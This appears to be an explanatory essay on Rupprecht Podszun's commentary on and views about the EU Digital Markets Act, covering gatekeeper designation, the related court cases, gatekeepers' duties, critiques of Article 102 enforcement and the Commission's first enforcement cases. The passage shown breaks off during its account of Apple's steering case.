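# Rupprecht Podszun on the EU Digital Markets Act and gatekeeper regulation

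## The Digital Markets Act and the commentary Podszun edited

Rupprecht Podszun is a German law professor who holds the chair for civil law and German and European competition law at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. Competition law deals with cartels, mergers and dominant companies. Podszun gave expert evidence on the Digital Markets Act to the Bundestag and the European Parliament. He also helps run the competition-law blog D'Kart and SCiDA, a German-British research project on regulating digital markets.

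The Digital Markets Act (DMA), Regulation 2022/1925, is the European Union law that sets rules of conduct for the largest digital platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which companies the rules bind. These companies are called gatekeepers in the Act because many businesses can hardly reach their customers online without them. The rules apply in advance, which Rijo (2026) treats as central to the Act's definition in *Explaining Digital Markets Act*. By contrast, under Article 102 TFEU, the older treaty rule against abuse of a dominant position, an authority has to prove dominance and abuse before it can forbid anything.

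The Act aims to make markets contestable, so that rivals can enter and challenge the established company, and to ensure fairness between a platform and the businesses that depend on it. The Commission named the first gatekeepers in September 2023, and they had to comply from March 2024.

### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Act covers ten kinds of service, which it calls core platform services: online intermediation (mainly marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. A company becomes a gatekeeper when the Commission designates it in a decision that names both the company and the particular services. Microsoft, for instance, is a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn but not for its search engine Bing.

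Article 3(1) sets three criteria, and Article 3(2) sets numerical thresholds for each. If a company reaches the thresholds, the Commission presumes that it meets the criteria.

| Criterion, Article 3(1) | Presumption, Article 3(2) |
| --- | --- |
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
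| The service is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably soon | The user numbers hold in each of the last three financial years |

The company itself checks whether it passes the thresholds and, if it does, has two months to notify the Commission. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper, and the company has six months after designation to comply.

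Under Article 3(5), a company over the thresholds can still present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, it does not meet the criteria despite its numbers. If those arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the Commission can open a market investigation, a formal inquiry with its own timetable. If they don't, it can reject them at once. Arguments about how to define the market or about the efficiencies a service brings do not count. Some companies have succeeded despite these limits. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways, and in February 2024, after market investigations, it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising business.

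Conversely, Article 3(8) lets the Commission designate a company that misses the thresholds if a market investigation shows that it meets the three criteria. The Commission used this route in April 2024 to designate Apple for its tablet system iPadOS, which had eleven times the required number of business users but somewhat too few end users. It is using the same route for cloud computing. In June 2026, it announced its preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are gateways although they miss the thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). No designation had followed by 6 December, when Pritchard (2026) reported in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that one was coming, citing only unnamed sources.

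### TikTok in court, and the judgments since

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, went through all of these steps. Its EU turnover was well below €7.5 billion, but its market value was above €75 billion, and meeting either threshold is enough. TikTok had reported about 125 million monthly users in the EU in early 2023, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance did not dispute that it passed the thresholds but argued that it was the exceptional case. The Commission disagreed and designated it on 5 September 2023. In November, ByteDance asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the decision. The court expedited the case and dismissed the action after eight months, as Lawyers Week's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance* (2024) records.

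The reasoning in the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-1077/23* (2024) follows the three criteria. On impact, ByteDance argued that its market value came mostly from China and so showed little about its impact in Europe. The court replied that a high global value, combined with many European users, reflects how much money a company can put behind a service and its potential to earn from those users. On the gateway criterion, ByteDance pointed out that it had no ecosystem of linked products and that its users also used other networks. The court replied that TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram since its European launch in 2018, and that young people in particular spent more time on it than on its rivals.

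ByteDance's best argument against having an entrenched position was that it was a challenger, and a vulnerable one, because Meta and Google had copied its short-video format with Reels and Shorts. The court replied that TikTok had kept and even strengthened its position despite those copies. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but TikTok is probably the clearest recent case of a newcomer contesting a market that Meta held, which the Act is meant to encourage, and the court treated its success as proof of entrenchment. Three years of user numbers cannot be used to distinguish an old incumbent from a challenger that has recently won. Only the rebuttal can do that, so it matters a great deal how hard rebuttal is.

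That question is now before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At the hearing in May 2026, before fifteen judges, ByteDance's lawyer said that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok users also use several other platforms, as Foo (2026) reported in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*. A business can therefore reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok. The figure doesn't settle much by itself, because advertisers care about the remaining 20 to 30 percent and how much attention the others give to each app.

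On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, whose opinion does not bind the court, proposed dismissing ByteDance's appeal. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi would ask a company to show its case with a "high degree of plausibility". ByteDance had wanted doubts to be enough, while the Act's words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" suggested a standard closer to certainty. Schrepel also notes that the court asked for an opinion on only part of the appeal, so the opinion does not cover three parts of ByteDance's case.

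The General Court has also ruled in the cases of two other companies. Foo and Landauro (2026) report in *Meta loses challenge against EU gatekeeper label for Messenger* that Meta lost over Messenger on 3 June 2026 but won over Marketplace, its classified-ads service. The win had little practical effect, because the Commission had already taken Marketplace off the list in April 2025, when the service no longer had 10,000 business users.

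Apple's case, decided on 8 July 2026, depended on whether its five app stores, for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV, counted as one service. Apple argued that they were five separate services and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The judges held that all five serve the same purpose, connecting developers with users, and that the differences Apple cited were mostly differences between devices. If Apple had won, a company could have reduced its obligations by dividing a service into small enough parts.

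The General Court dismissed the rest of Apple's case without ruling on its substance. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *The General Court dismisses Apple's actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026) that Apple could not challenge the classification of iMessage as a core platform service, because the classification alone imposes no duty. Apple also could not use a case about its designation to argue that the Act's interoperability duty is unlawful, because that duty is not the legal basis for the designation. The judgment therefore confirms Apple's gatekeeper status but does not decide whether the interoperability duty is lawful.

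After these cases the list of gatekeepers has seven companies:

| Gatekeeper | Designated services |
| --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Google Search, Maps, Play, Shopping, YouTube, Android, Chrome, advertising |
| Amazon | Marketplace, advertising |
| Apple | App Store, iOS, iPadOS, Safari |
| Booking (since May 2024) | Booking.com |
| ByteDance | TikTok |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, advertising |
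| Microsoft | Windows, LinkedIn |

Podszun had expected more gatekeepers. He predicted 10 to 20 companies in Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's 2023 announcement *Digital Markets Act: First comprehensive commentary from Düsseldorf*. The cloud decisions would not raise the number, since Amazon and Microsoft are already on the list.

### What gatekeepers must do

A gatekeeper's duties are in Articles 5, 6 and 7 and apply without a further decision, but the Commission can specify how a particular company must comply with those in Articles 6 and 7. There are few exceptions. The Commission can suspend a duty that threatens the economic viability of a gatekeeper's business in the EU and grant exemptions for public health or public security.

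Several duties concern data. Under Article 5(2) a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services unless the user consents, and under Article 6(2) it may not use the non-public data of its business customers to compete with them. Other provisions require it to give data to users who want to switch services, to businesses that want the data their own customers generate, and to rival search engines. From November 2023 Meta let Europeans on Facebook and Instagram choose between a paid subscription and advertising that drew on their combined data. In April 2025 the Commission decided that this was not the free choice Article 5(2) requires, and fined Meta €200 million.

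Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above those of rivals, a form of self-preferencing. In March 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over how Google Search displays Google's own shopping, flight and hotel services. A year later it told Alphabet of its preliminary view that the display breaks the rule.

Steering means telling customers that they can buy the same thing elsewhere, often for less. Article 5(4) requires gatekeepers to let businesses do this free of charge. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could point users to offers outside the App Store. Apple is challenging the fine in a case separate from the one about its designation, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025). The bans on tying are closely related. A gatekeeper may not, for example, make app developers use its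 own payment system or make registration with one core platform service a condition for using another.

Interoperability means that products from different companies work together. Gatekeepers must allow other companies' app stores on their operating systems (Article 6(4)) and give makers of other devices and services free access to the same system features that their own products use (Article 6(7)). In March 2025 the Commission told Apple in detail what this involves for the iPhone, including how notifications should reach another manufacturer's watch. Because of Article 7, which covers only messaging, Meta began letting WhatsApp users in Europe exchange messages with people on two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, in late 2025.

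The last group concerns the terms on which businesses get access. Article 6(12) requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions for app stores, search engines and social networks. Articles 5(9) and 5(10) entitle advertisers and publishers to know what they pay and receive for each advertisement. In November 2025 the Commission opened proceedings over a Google policy that demotes news sites carrying certain commercial content from partners. Google says the policy combats spam. Publishers say it cuts off a normal way of earning money, and the Commission has to decide whether the conditions are fair.

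### The commentary

Much of this is open to interpretation, including what counts as a free choice, a fair condition or a ranking. German lawyers look for answers to such questions in a commentary, a book that explains a statute article by article in numbered paragraphs, which lawyers cite in court. Podszun edited the first comprehensive commentary on the DMA, a 686-page book published in German in 2023. The 603-page English edition followed in March 2024 from Nomos, Beck and Hart. It is a full revision, not a translation, according to the university's later announcement, *Digital Markets Act: New commentary in English*, and it appeared on the day the Commission opened its first infringement proceedings, against Alphabet, Apple and Meta.

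Podszun (2024) wrote in the foreword to *Digital Markets Act* that the Commission had so far taken no decisions except designations. The ByteDance judgment, the fines and the instructions to Apple all came later, so the chapters' statements on those points are predictions.

Articles 5 to 7 take up about 180 pages, more than a third of the commentary proper. Article 39 gets 22 pages, although on its face it only regulates how national courts and the Commission cooperate, because the book discusses private lawsuits against gatekeepers in general there. Designation gets nine pages, which looks thin now that *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* (2025), a journal article, devotes 27 to the first 34 designation decisions.

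Fourteen people wrote the English edition. Eight are lawyers in private practice, among them Silke Heinz, who has acted for complainants against gatekeepers, and Rüdiger Lahme, who specialises in civil litigation and actions for damages. Podszun and Alexander Kirk come from the Düsseldorf chair. Philipp Bongartz came from there too, but by the time the book appeared he was a case handler in the Commission's DMA team, and a footnote marks his opinions as his own. Sophie Gappa and Thorsten Käseberg work on competition policy in the German economics ministry, and Gappa negotiated the government's position on the Act. Andreas Schwab steered the Act through the European Parliament as rapporteur, the member in charge of a bill.

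This was a sensible team for a law with almost no case law. People who sat in the negotiations know which wording was a compromise and what each side thought it had won, and litigators notice where a duty will be hard to prove. But some of the team were explaining their own work. A negotiator may find a clause clearer than it is because he remembers what it was for, while a judge has to go by the text and the stated aims. Podszun did not claim to be neutral about the outcome either. In the 2023 announcement he wondered "whether the gatekeeper regulation will work the way we want it to". None of the fourteen is listed as an employee of a gatekeeper or as an engineer, although much of Articles 6 and 7 is about software.

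Each chapter gives the view of its author, who is not always Podszun, the book's editor. The table of contents lists articles and page numbers but not authors, so anyone quoting the book has to check the name on the chapter. Podszun wrote the German edition's introduction, which covers the Act's origins, aims and regulatory principles. A careless reader could easily wrongly credit him with that edition's discussion of private lawsuits, which criticises some German lower courts for undermining the practice of bundling claims by assignment.

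An academic reviewer praised the German edition soon after it came out, and valued it most where the Act is unclear, as with the word "ranking" in Article 6(5). If the word covers only the order of search results, Google could list a rival first while giving its own service a large picture box. The commentary argues that "ranking" also covers how results are presented. The reviewer found this convincing, partly because one of the Act's recitals supports it.

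His reservations were mostly about the law. He doubted that more and more consent clicks would solve problems of market power or privacy. He also contrasted the Act's description of its duties as clear and unambiguous with the several hundred pages needed to explain them. The German heading of Article 6 refers to duties that the Commission may "possibly" have to specify further, and he suggested changing this to "most probably".

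## Why Podszun thinks Article 102 was not enough

The Commission already had powers over large platforms before the Act. It fined Google three times under Article 102 TFEU between 2017 and 2019, for a total of more than €8 billion. Podszun argued in a 2023 article that competition law had still failed, because it achieved too little and came too late to keep markets open. He blames slow procedures, vague law and the kind of economics that European authorities adopted shortly before the platforms grew large.

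### The economics

From the early 2000s, EU competition law followed the "more economic approach". The older rules banned some kinds of conduct outright. Under the new approach, an authority asks whether the conduct harms consumers in the individual case, often using models and a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Podszun accepts that competition law needed the change, because enforcement had lost touch with economic research. But the analysis takes a lot of staff and time, and companies can hardly predict the result.

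Competition law was also late to adopt new economic theories, because lawyers take up a theory only once it looks robust. Its models therefore came from older industries. Economists already knew about network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, and about markets that tip towards a single company. But authorities had no ready method for assessing a business that combined these effects with huge amounts of data and a growing set of linked services.

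Podszun also objects that authorities read the goal of "consumer welfare" mainly as lower prices, which economists can calculate. They neglected innovation and choice, which are harder to model, and the older political aim of limiting private power. This matters a lot for search engines and social networks, where users pay nothing and a price-based test has little to measure.

He finds the same weakness outside Article 102. The Commission cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp without conditions, and national authorities reached different decisions on the clauses that stopped hotels from undercutting Booking.com. The WhatsApp example is a poor argument for the Act, though, because Article 14 only requires gatekeepers to report their acquisitions and gives the Commission no new power to block them.

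### Google Shopping

Podszun's main example is the case about Google's price-comparison service. Google displayed its own service prominently in its search results and ranked rivals such as Idealo lower, where few people look. The Commission began investigating in 2010 after rivals complained. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to stop.

Podszun first criticises the theory of harm, the economic explanation of why conduct damages competition. Article 102 is so broad that lawyers work with established types of abuse, and favouring one's own service in a ranking was not clearly one of them. Judges might find that the facts did not fit if the Commission used an existing type, or ask for precedent if it announced a new one. Podszun thinks the Commission avoided a clear choice, and that the General Court had to supply its own theory when it upheld the decision in November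 2021. The Commission had reason to worry about losing in court, since the same court annulled its decisions against Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

The remedy was weak too. Google let rival comparison services bid for places in its shopping box, and Podszun cites critics who found that this changed very little or even left Google better off. He also does not think fines deter a company with so much cash. The €2.42 billion fine came to about 2.5 percent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue.

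Finally, the case was slow. When Podszun wrote, 13 years had passed without a final ruling. That ruling came on 10 September 2024, when the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal and upheld the fine. But the judges also said that a dominant company does not break Article 102 every time it favours its own products. They found Google's conduct abusive because of the particular circumstances, including how much comparison sites depended on traffic from Google's search engine and how hard that traffic was to replace.

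Google Shopping is better evidence that enforcement was slow than that economics made it slow. Pınar Akman, a competition lawyer at the University of Leeds, calls it a common but unrepresentative example. Akman (2022) points out in *Regulating Competition in Digital Platform Markets* that the Commission spent part of the seven years before its decision negotiating several rounds of promises from Google, and that it issued two sets of formal charges. She cites an estimate that the average abuse case takes five years to reach a Commission decision. A market can tip in less time than that, so Podszun's point about speed still holds. His explanation for the delay is weaker, because some of the time went to negotiation rather than economic modelling.

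### Standards and rules

Legal theorists distinguish between standards, which are broad and get their content from later cases, and rules, which set out in advance what is forbidden. Podszun uses this distinction to explain what the Act changes. The two provisions that cover Google's conduct show the contrast most clearly.

| | Article 102 TFEU | Article 6(5) DMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it forbids | "Any abuse" of a dominant position | To "treat more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" one's own products than similar ones |
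| Whom it binds | A company that the authority shows to be dominant in a defined market | A company that the Commission has already designated |
| What the authority has to show | Conduct outside normal competition that can harm competition | Better treatment of the gatekeeper's own products |
| Efficiency defence | Yes | No |

Much of the work in an Article 102 case is defining the market and proving dominance and effects. The Act requires none of this, and that does seem to make cases faster. In the Shopping case, the Commission took from November 2010 to April 2015 to send Google formal charges. Under the Act, it took one year, to March 2025, to give Alphabet its preliminary view on similar conduct, although it could draw on what it had learned in the earlier case.

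Podszun thinks the difference between Article 102 and the Act is how easily a company can know what it has to do. The usual contrast, that competition law acts afterwards and regulation acts beforehand, is not quite right in his view, because companies have to obey Article 102 from the start too, and the Commission checks compliance with the Act after the fact. Article 6(5) of the Act is a mixed case, because its second sentence requires "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" for ranking, and fairness is a standard whose meaning someone will have to work out case by case.

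The Act's lack of an efficiency defence is a larger break with competition law. A dominant company can normally argue that a practice benefits consumers enough to outweigh the harm to competition. Google argued in the Shopping case that its display made search better. A gatekeeper cannot use this argument to justify a breach of the Act. Podszun attributes this to the Act's different goals, fairness and contestability. He argues that an efficiency gain cannot make up for unfair treatment because the two belong to different categories. He compares the Act to postal regulation, which can require daily delivery to remote regions even though this is inefficient.

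This argument works better for fairness than for contestability. Whether rivals can enter a market is an economic question, and the same practice can improve a product and keep rivals out. The lawmakers decided in advance that keeping rivals out counts for more. Podszun himself finds the Act's goals rather unspecific, which makes it harder to say exactly what takes priority over efficiency. The practical argument against a general efficiency defence seems stronger to me than the one from categories, because such a defence would bring back the expert reports and long individual assessments that the Act was supposed to end.

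### Reading the Act as ordinary law

If the Act consists of rules, lawyers should be able to read it like any other statute. In *DMA AI IKK*, a blog column from the month the obligations took effect, Podszun (2024) compares its drafting technique to that of a block exemption regulation, which lists the conditions under which whole classes of agreements, for example between manufacturers and dealers, escape the EU's ban on restrictive agreements. Companies check their contracts against the list. He argues that lawyers should interpret the Act with the methods they learned in their first classes on contract law, though he admits that this feels strange to competition lawyers, who have become used to economic arguments.

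The comparison holds for the style of the text, but a badly drawn line has different consequences. An agreement that falls outside a block exemption is not automatically illegal, since the parties can still defend it on its own merits. A gatekeeper whose conduct falls under one of the Act's prohibitions cannot defend it that way, apart from the narrow exceptions, so the Act's exact wording matters more.

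On 9 February 2024 the president of the General Court, Marc van der Woude, refused to suspend ByteDance's gatekeeper designation while its case was pending. He found that ByteDance had not substantiated its claim that the Act's duties could cause "significant and potentially 'existential'" harm. But he also mentioned a "lack of precision" regarding Article 5(2), the rule on combining personal data. Podszun could not tell whether he meant the law, ByteDance's submission or both. Podszun adds that no court would say such a thing about Article 102, because everyone knows that it is imprecise.

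When the Commission opened its first proceedings that March, two observers with very different sympathies made a related complaint. Kayvan Jebelli, a Brussels consultant whom Podszun describes as sympathetic to Silicon Valley, said that gatekeepers still lacked a clear sense of their obligations. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, asked sarcastically whether the Act was not supposed to be "self-executing", that is, binding without a further decision. Podszun replied that the ban on murder is self-executing too, and that people still break it. His reply answers Valletti but not really Jebelli, because disputes about the Act are often about what a duty means. For example, both sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether "ranking" covers the size of a picture box.

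### Three laws at once

Article 1(6) of the Act leaves EU and national competition law, including Article 102, in force, so the Commission can still bring an abuse case against a gatekeeper. However, Article 1(5) forbids member states from imposing further obligations on gatekeepers for the purpose of making markets contestable and fair.

Germany had already adopted its own rule, section 19a of its competition act, in January 2021. The Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, first establishes that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". It can then prohibit that company from engaging in particular practices listed in the statute. It made this finding first for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, and later for Apple and Microsoft. Unlike the Act, section 19a binds a company to a specific prohibition only after a decision by the authority. The company can still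 try to justify its conduct, but it bears the burden of proof.

Section 19a still applies alongside the Act because it is competition law and Article 1(6) lets national competition rules add obligations for gatekeepers. In October 2023, for example, Google promised the Bundeskartellamt that it would give users more choice over how it combines their data in more than 25 services, including Gmail, that the Act's own rule did not cover. The German legislature also linked the Act to competition law by applying German antitrust damages law to breaches of the Act, a choice that Franck (2025) examines in a paper on lawsuits against gatekeepers.

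The boundary is less clear for other national laws. *Gatekeeper's Potential Privilege* attributes this to the Act's failure to define its two objectives. Laws on unfair competition or particular sectors may pursue overlapping aims, and Article 1(5) might then stop a member state from applying them to gatekeepers, so a small platform would have to obey a national rule that did not bind Google.

Another worry is double punishment. *The Digital Markets Act and EU Antitrust Enforcement* (2022) describes the Act's prohibitions as "effectively a synopsis of past and ongoing antitrust cases" and holds that the Act protects the same legal interests as competition law. If so, two authorities could each punish a company for the same conduct. In March 2022 the Court of Justice allowed parallel proceedings in a case about the Belgian postal company bpost, provided that clear rules make them foreseeable,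 the authorities coordinate and the combined penalty is proportionate. The dispute also bears directly on the efficiency defence, because Podszun's argument for leaving that defence out depends on the Act having goals of its own, while the argument about double punishment rests on the premise that it does not.

### Akman, and Schweitzer and Gutmann

Akman wrote about the draft Act, before the final negotiations. She expressly leaves open whether regulation in advance was the right choice, and she grants that it can deal with barriers to entry better than competition law can. She also discloses that Google once commissioned an article from her about the search case. She objects that the Commission had not proved its claims and had chosen the wrong kind of rule.

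The draft assumed that a few platforms capture most of the value of digital services and that their users are locked in. Akman found no figures for the first claim, and the study supporting the second had interviewed nine consumers. Her own survey of more than 11,000 platform users in ten countries found people using several competing services for every type of platform she asked about, and a fair number had recently switched. This weakens the general claim about lock-in, but users may still be locked in where using two services at once is rare or pointless, as with mobile operating systems, since few people carry two phones to have both.

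She expects rules without individual assessment to be less accurate. An authority that examines actual effects can allow a harmless or useful practice, whereas a fixed prohibition bans it too. When she wrote, the General Court had just largely upheld the Commission's Google Shopping decision, but none of the Commission decisions against large platforms on which the draft drew had yet survived review by both EU courts. The Court of Justice has since upheld Google Shopping too, but its reasoning also illustrates her argument. If self-preferencing is abusive only in some circumstances, then Article 6(5) forbids some conduct that Article 102 allows. Podszun would accept that, because he thought the error that had actually occurred was under-enforcement.

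Akman also doubts that such rules save much work. Seven of the draft's 18 obligations required gatekeepers to refrain from something. To check compliance, the Commission has to find out what the company did, much as in a competition case, and turning the result of an old case into a rule does not make the facts simpler. She would have preferred positive duties, which a company can report on. The proceedings over Google Search partly support her view, since they involve a real investigation, but the Commission does not have to define the market or establish dominance.

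Heike Schweitzer and F. Gutmann challenged the premise that competition law could not cope with digital platforms. Podszun cites their 2021 survey of European and national cases on platform conduct as a different reading of the record. Competition law had certainly been applied to a wide range of that conduct. Akman traces the Act's data rule to the Bundeskartellamt's case against Facebook, its rule on prices to cases about hotel portals and Amazon, and its steering rule to the case about Apple's App Store. *Revising the Competition Law Rulebook for Digital Markets in Europe* treats the General Court's Google Shopping judgment as a major step towards defining when self-preferencing is abusive.

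Article 102 and its national counterparts could cover these practices, and Podszun mostly doesn't deny it. He grants that, in theory, their broad clauses are open to new developments, but argues that they fell short in practice. The German Facebook proceedings, which began in 2016 and ended in October 2024, support his argument.

### Consumers and the missing features

Podszun anticipates the objection that people like the gatekeepers' products and that the Act may make them less convenient by adding choice screens and consent buttons and by making integrated services harder to offer. He mentions a German survey in which 43 percent of internet users found cookie banners annoying. He replies that the Act's goals go beyond short-term convenience to consumer choice and fair conditions for businesses. He also argues that gatekeepers control much of the information people use to form their preferences,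 so those preferences deserve less deference than they seem to.

Since then, the inconvenience to EU users has grown from extra clicks to delayed or missing features. Apple held back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI functions, from iPhones in the EU in 2024 and released it there in spring 2025. Late in 2025 it delayed live translation through its AirPods earphones by about three months. In June 2026 it announced that a new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's system update. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, regulators had accepted none of its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that there was no release date. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported that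 each side blamed the other.

The Act clearly played a part in Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from some devices in the EU. Apple planned to offer it to EU users on Mac computers and the Vision headset, whose operating systems are not designated under the Act. The same privacy law applies to users on every device, so a general dislike of European regulation cannot explain the difference. The Act does not forbid Siri AI, but it requires Apple to give rivals access to the functions its own services use, and Apple decided not to release the product on those terms. Apple may have a real security problem, or it may be trying to put pressure on the Commission, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

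Podszun's second reply does not help much here. It fits a search engine that decides what its users see, but manipulated information has little to do with why someone wants a phone to translate a conversation. His first reply is better, but it requires people to accept a loss now for a benefit later, and at some point they will want to see the benefit. After the Siri announcement, Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026) asked what consumers and founders had measurably gained. An answer would have to show that rival assistants or devices became better or cheaper because Apple had to give them access.

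### Power that stays

Classic regulation deals with railways or pipelines, where nobody expects a second network and the law controls how the owner behaves. Podszun thinks several platforms have become comparable, and he notes that the General Court called Google's search engine "akin to an essential facility". EU telecoms law permits special regulation where barriers to entry are high and lasting, the market is not moving towards competition, and competition law alone cannot fix the problem. He thinks most of the services covered by the Digital Markets Act meet that test.

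Akman objects that comparing these services to utilities obscures how different they are from one another. A marketplace and an operating system use different technologies and business models, and "gatekeeping" is not a line of business. Podszun concedes part of this. He finds it striking that the Act treats video-sharing and advertising like operating systems, even though operating systems are much closer to monopolies. He justifies the Act's breadth on the grounds that gatekeepers link their services into one ecosystem. This justification is harder to apply to ByteDance, whose only designated service is TikTok.

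Podszun does not expect the Act to turn gatekeepers into ordinary competitors, although contestability is one of its two stated aims. The Act's obligations mainly stop a gatekeeper from extending its power into further services and make it treat users more fairly. They leave its position in the original market largely intact, and he expects only a disruptive new technology to change that. Telecoms regulators could withdraw many of their rules once competition had arrived, but Podszun sees no comparable plan in the Act, even though the Commission must review each gatekeeper's status every three years.

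He also concedes that the winners may be other gatekeepers. When a gatekeeper has to open its data or its operating system, the largest companies are often the best equipped to take advantage. In December 2024 Apple complained that Meta had made 15 requests for access to its technology under the DMA, more than any other company. Apple had an interest in saying so, but the complaint fits the pattern Podszun described. One remedy he discusses would exclude gatekeepers from the rights that the DMA gives to everyone else. The EU's Data Act of 2023 does something similar by barring gatekeepers from receiving data that users of connected devices choose to share. The DMA has no such exclusion, so Meta can invoke it against Apple on the same terms as a start-up.

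## How Podszun thinks the Act should be enforced

On 25 March 2024, 18 days after the gatekeepers' duties took effect, the Commission opened two investigations into Alphabet, two into Apple and one into Meta. Podszun was delighted and described the spirit of the Act as "Determined action, speedy & effective". He wrote that anyone who had hoped for a cosy "regulatory dialogue" was mistaken, because the lawmakers had deliberately deleted that phrase from the text.

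Many people had hoped that the Commission and the gatekeepers would cooperate. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission's Stick-Without-A-Carrot DMA Enforcement*, a blog post from May 2024, describes that cooperation as an illusion that had vanished. Others asked why self-executing rules need investigations at all. Podszun answered that question with his comparison to the ban on murder, which explains why such rules still need an enforcer but not how the enforcer should treat a company that has complied only partly, as is usually the case under the Act. Apple, for example, let developers link to offers outside the App Store but attached conditions and fees.

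Podszun had been milder two years earlier. In *Wettbewerb in der digitalisierten Wirtschaft*, a statement for the Bundestag, Podszun (2022) conceded that even gatekeepers would find it hard to implement so many vaguely worded duties at once. He suggested that the Commission help them with guidelines and a regulatory dialogue, and he expected confrontational enforcement to be difficult. By March 2024 he had seen the first compliance reports and wrote of "the pirouettes Apple & others perform to escape their new duties".

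### From suspicion to decision

Podszun makes the legal case for tough enforcement with Jasper van den Boom, then a researcher in Düsseldorf. *Procedures in the DMA* (van den Boom and Podszun, 2025) describes enforcement as escalating in three steps. The Act sets clear but narrow duties. The gatekeeper then has a lot of freedom to work out how to comply, and reports on this every year. If it fails to comply, the Commission reacts harshly. Van den Boom and Podszun want the Commission to be "enforcer first, and negotiator second".

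The Commission starts a formal case by deciding to open proceedings, and should try to finish within 12 months. If it finds a breach, it orders the gatekeeper to stop and to submit a compliance plan. It can add a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover if the company still does not comply. For the duties in Articles 6 and 7, it can instead issue a specification decision, which tells the gatekeeper what to do and should take six months. A gatekeeper can ask for this procedure, though the Commission may refuse, while the gatekeeper's business customers can only comment.

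Article 102 cases often end with the company offering commitments and the Commission making them binding, without anyone establishing whether the company broke the law. The Commission's first draft of the Act let it accept commitments for every kind of breach, but the European Parliament removed that power, and the final text allows commitments only in cases of systematic non-compliance. Van den Boom and Podszun conclude that the Commission may not use an informal settlement to get the same result.

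They apply this to a company that changes its conduct after the Commission has opened a case but before it decides. In their view, the Commission must still find non-compliance, although it can reward the company by lowering or waiving the fine. Otherwise a gatekeeper could try a weak solution, wait to see whether the Commission objects, and fix only the parts the Commission investigates. It could also undo those fixes later, because nothing would oblige it to keep them.

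The Act's text supports Van den Boom and Podszun less clearly than their conclusion suggests. Article 29(1) refers to a gatekeeper that "does not comply", in the present tense. Article 29(7) requires a decision to close a case without a finding of non-compliance, but it does not require the Commission to declare the conduct lawful. They answer both points by appealing to the Act's purpose and history. They also cite a 2024 report from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, under which the Commission could close a case because there is nothing left to do. The history doesn't quite rule this out, since Parliament rejected binding commitments, not the simple closing of a case. Their argument about gaming the system is stronger than their argument from history.

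Podszun wants the Commission to make a finding of non-compliance even when it waives the fine, because he never thought that fines alone deter such rich companies and a finding has other consequences. After three non-compliance decisions within eight years, the Commission can presume that a gatekeeper has broken its duties systematically. Cases that end informally don't count towards the three. If the company has also maintained or extended its position, the Commission can impose structural remedies, including a break-up. Podszun called a finding in the March 2024 cases "strike 1 out of 3", and he and van den Boom openly say that formal decisions will appeal to people who want to break gatekeepers up.

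### The first five cases

| Investigation opened in March 2024 | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Apple, browser choice and default settings (Article 6(3)) | Closed in April 2025 without a finding of non-compliance, after Apple made changes |
| Apple, steering in the App Store (Article 5(4)) | Non-compliance decision in April 2025, fine of €500 million |
| Meta, consent to combining data (Article 5(2)) | Non-compliance decision in April 2025, fine of €200 million |
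| Alphabet, steering in Google Play (Article 5(4)) | Fine in July 2026, part of a total of €890 million |
| Alphabet, self-preferencing in Google Search (Article 6(5)) | Fine in July 2026, part of the same total |

The browser case ended contrary to the position van den Boom and Podszun had taken in their article two months earlier. Apple changed its settings during the investigation, and the Commission closed the case and praised Apple's cooperation.

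Apple's steering case at first went as they would have wanted. The Commission gave its preliminary view in June 2024 and its decision in April 2025, only a month past the target. It fined Apple roughly 0.15 percent of its yearly turnover and ordered it to remove the restrictions. In June 2025 Apple relaxed its rules but introduced new fees. More than a year of talks followed, during which the Commission imposed no daily penalties.

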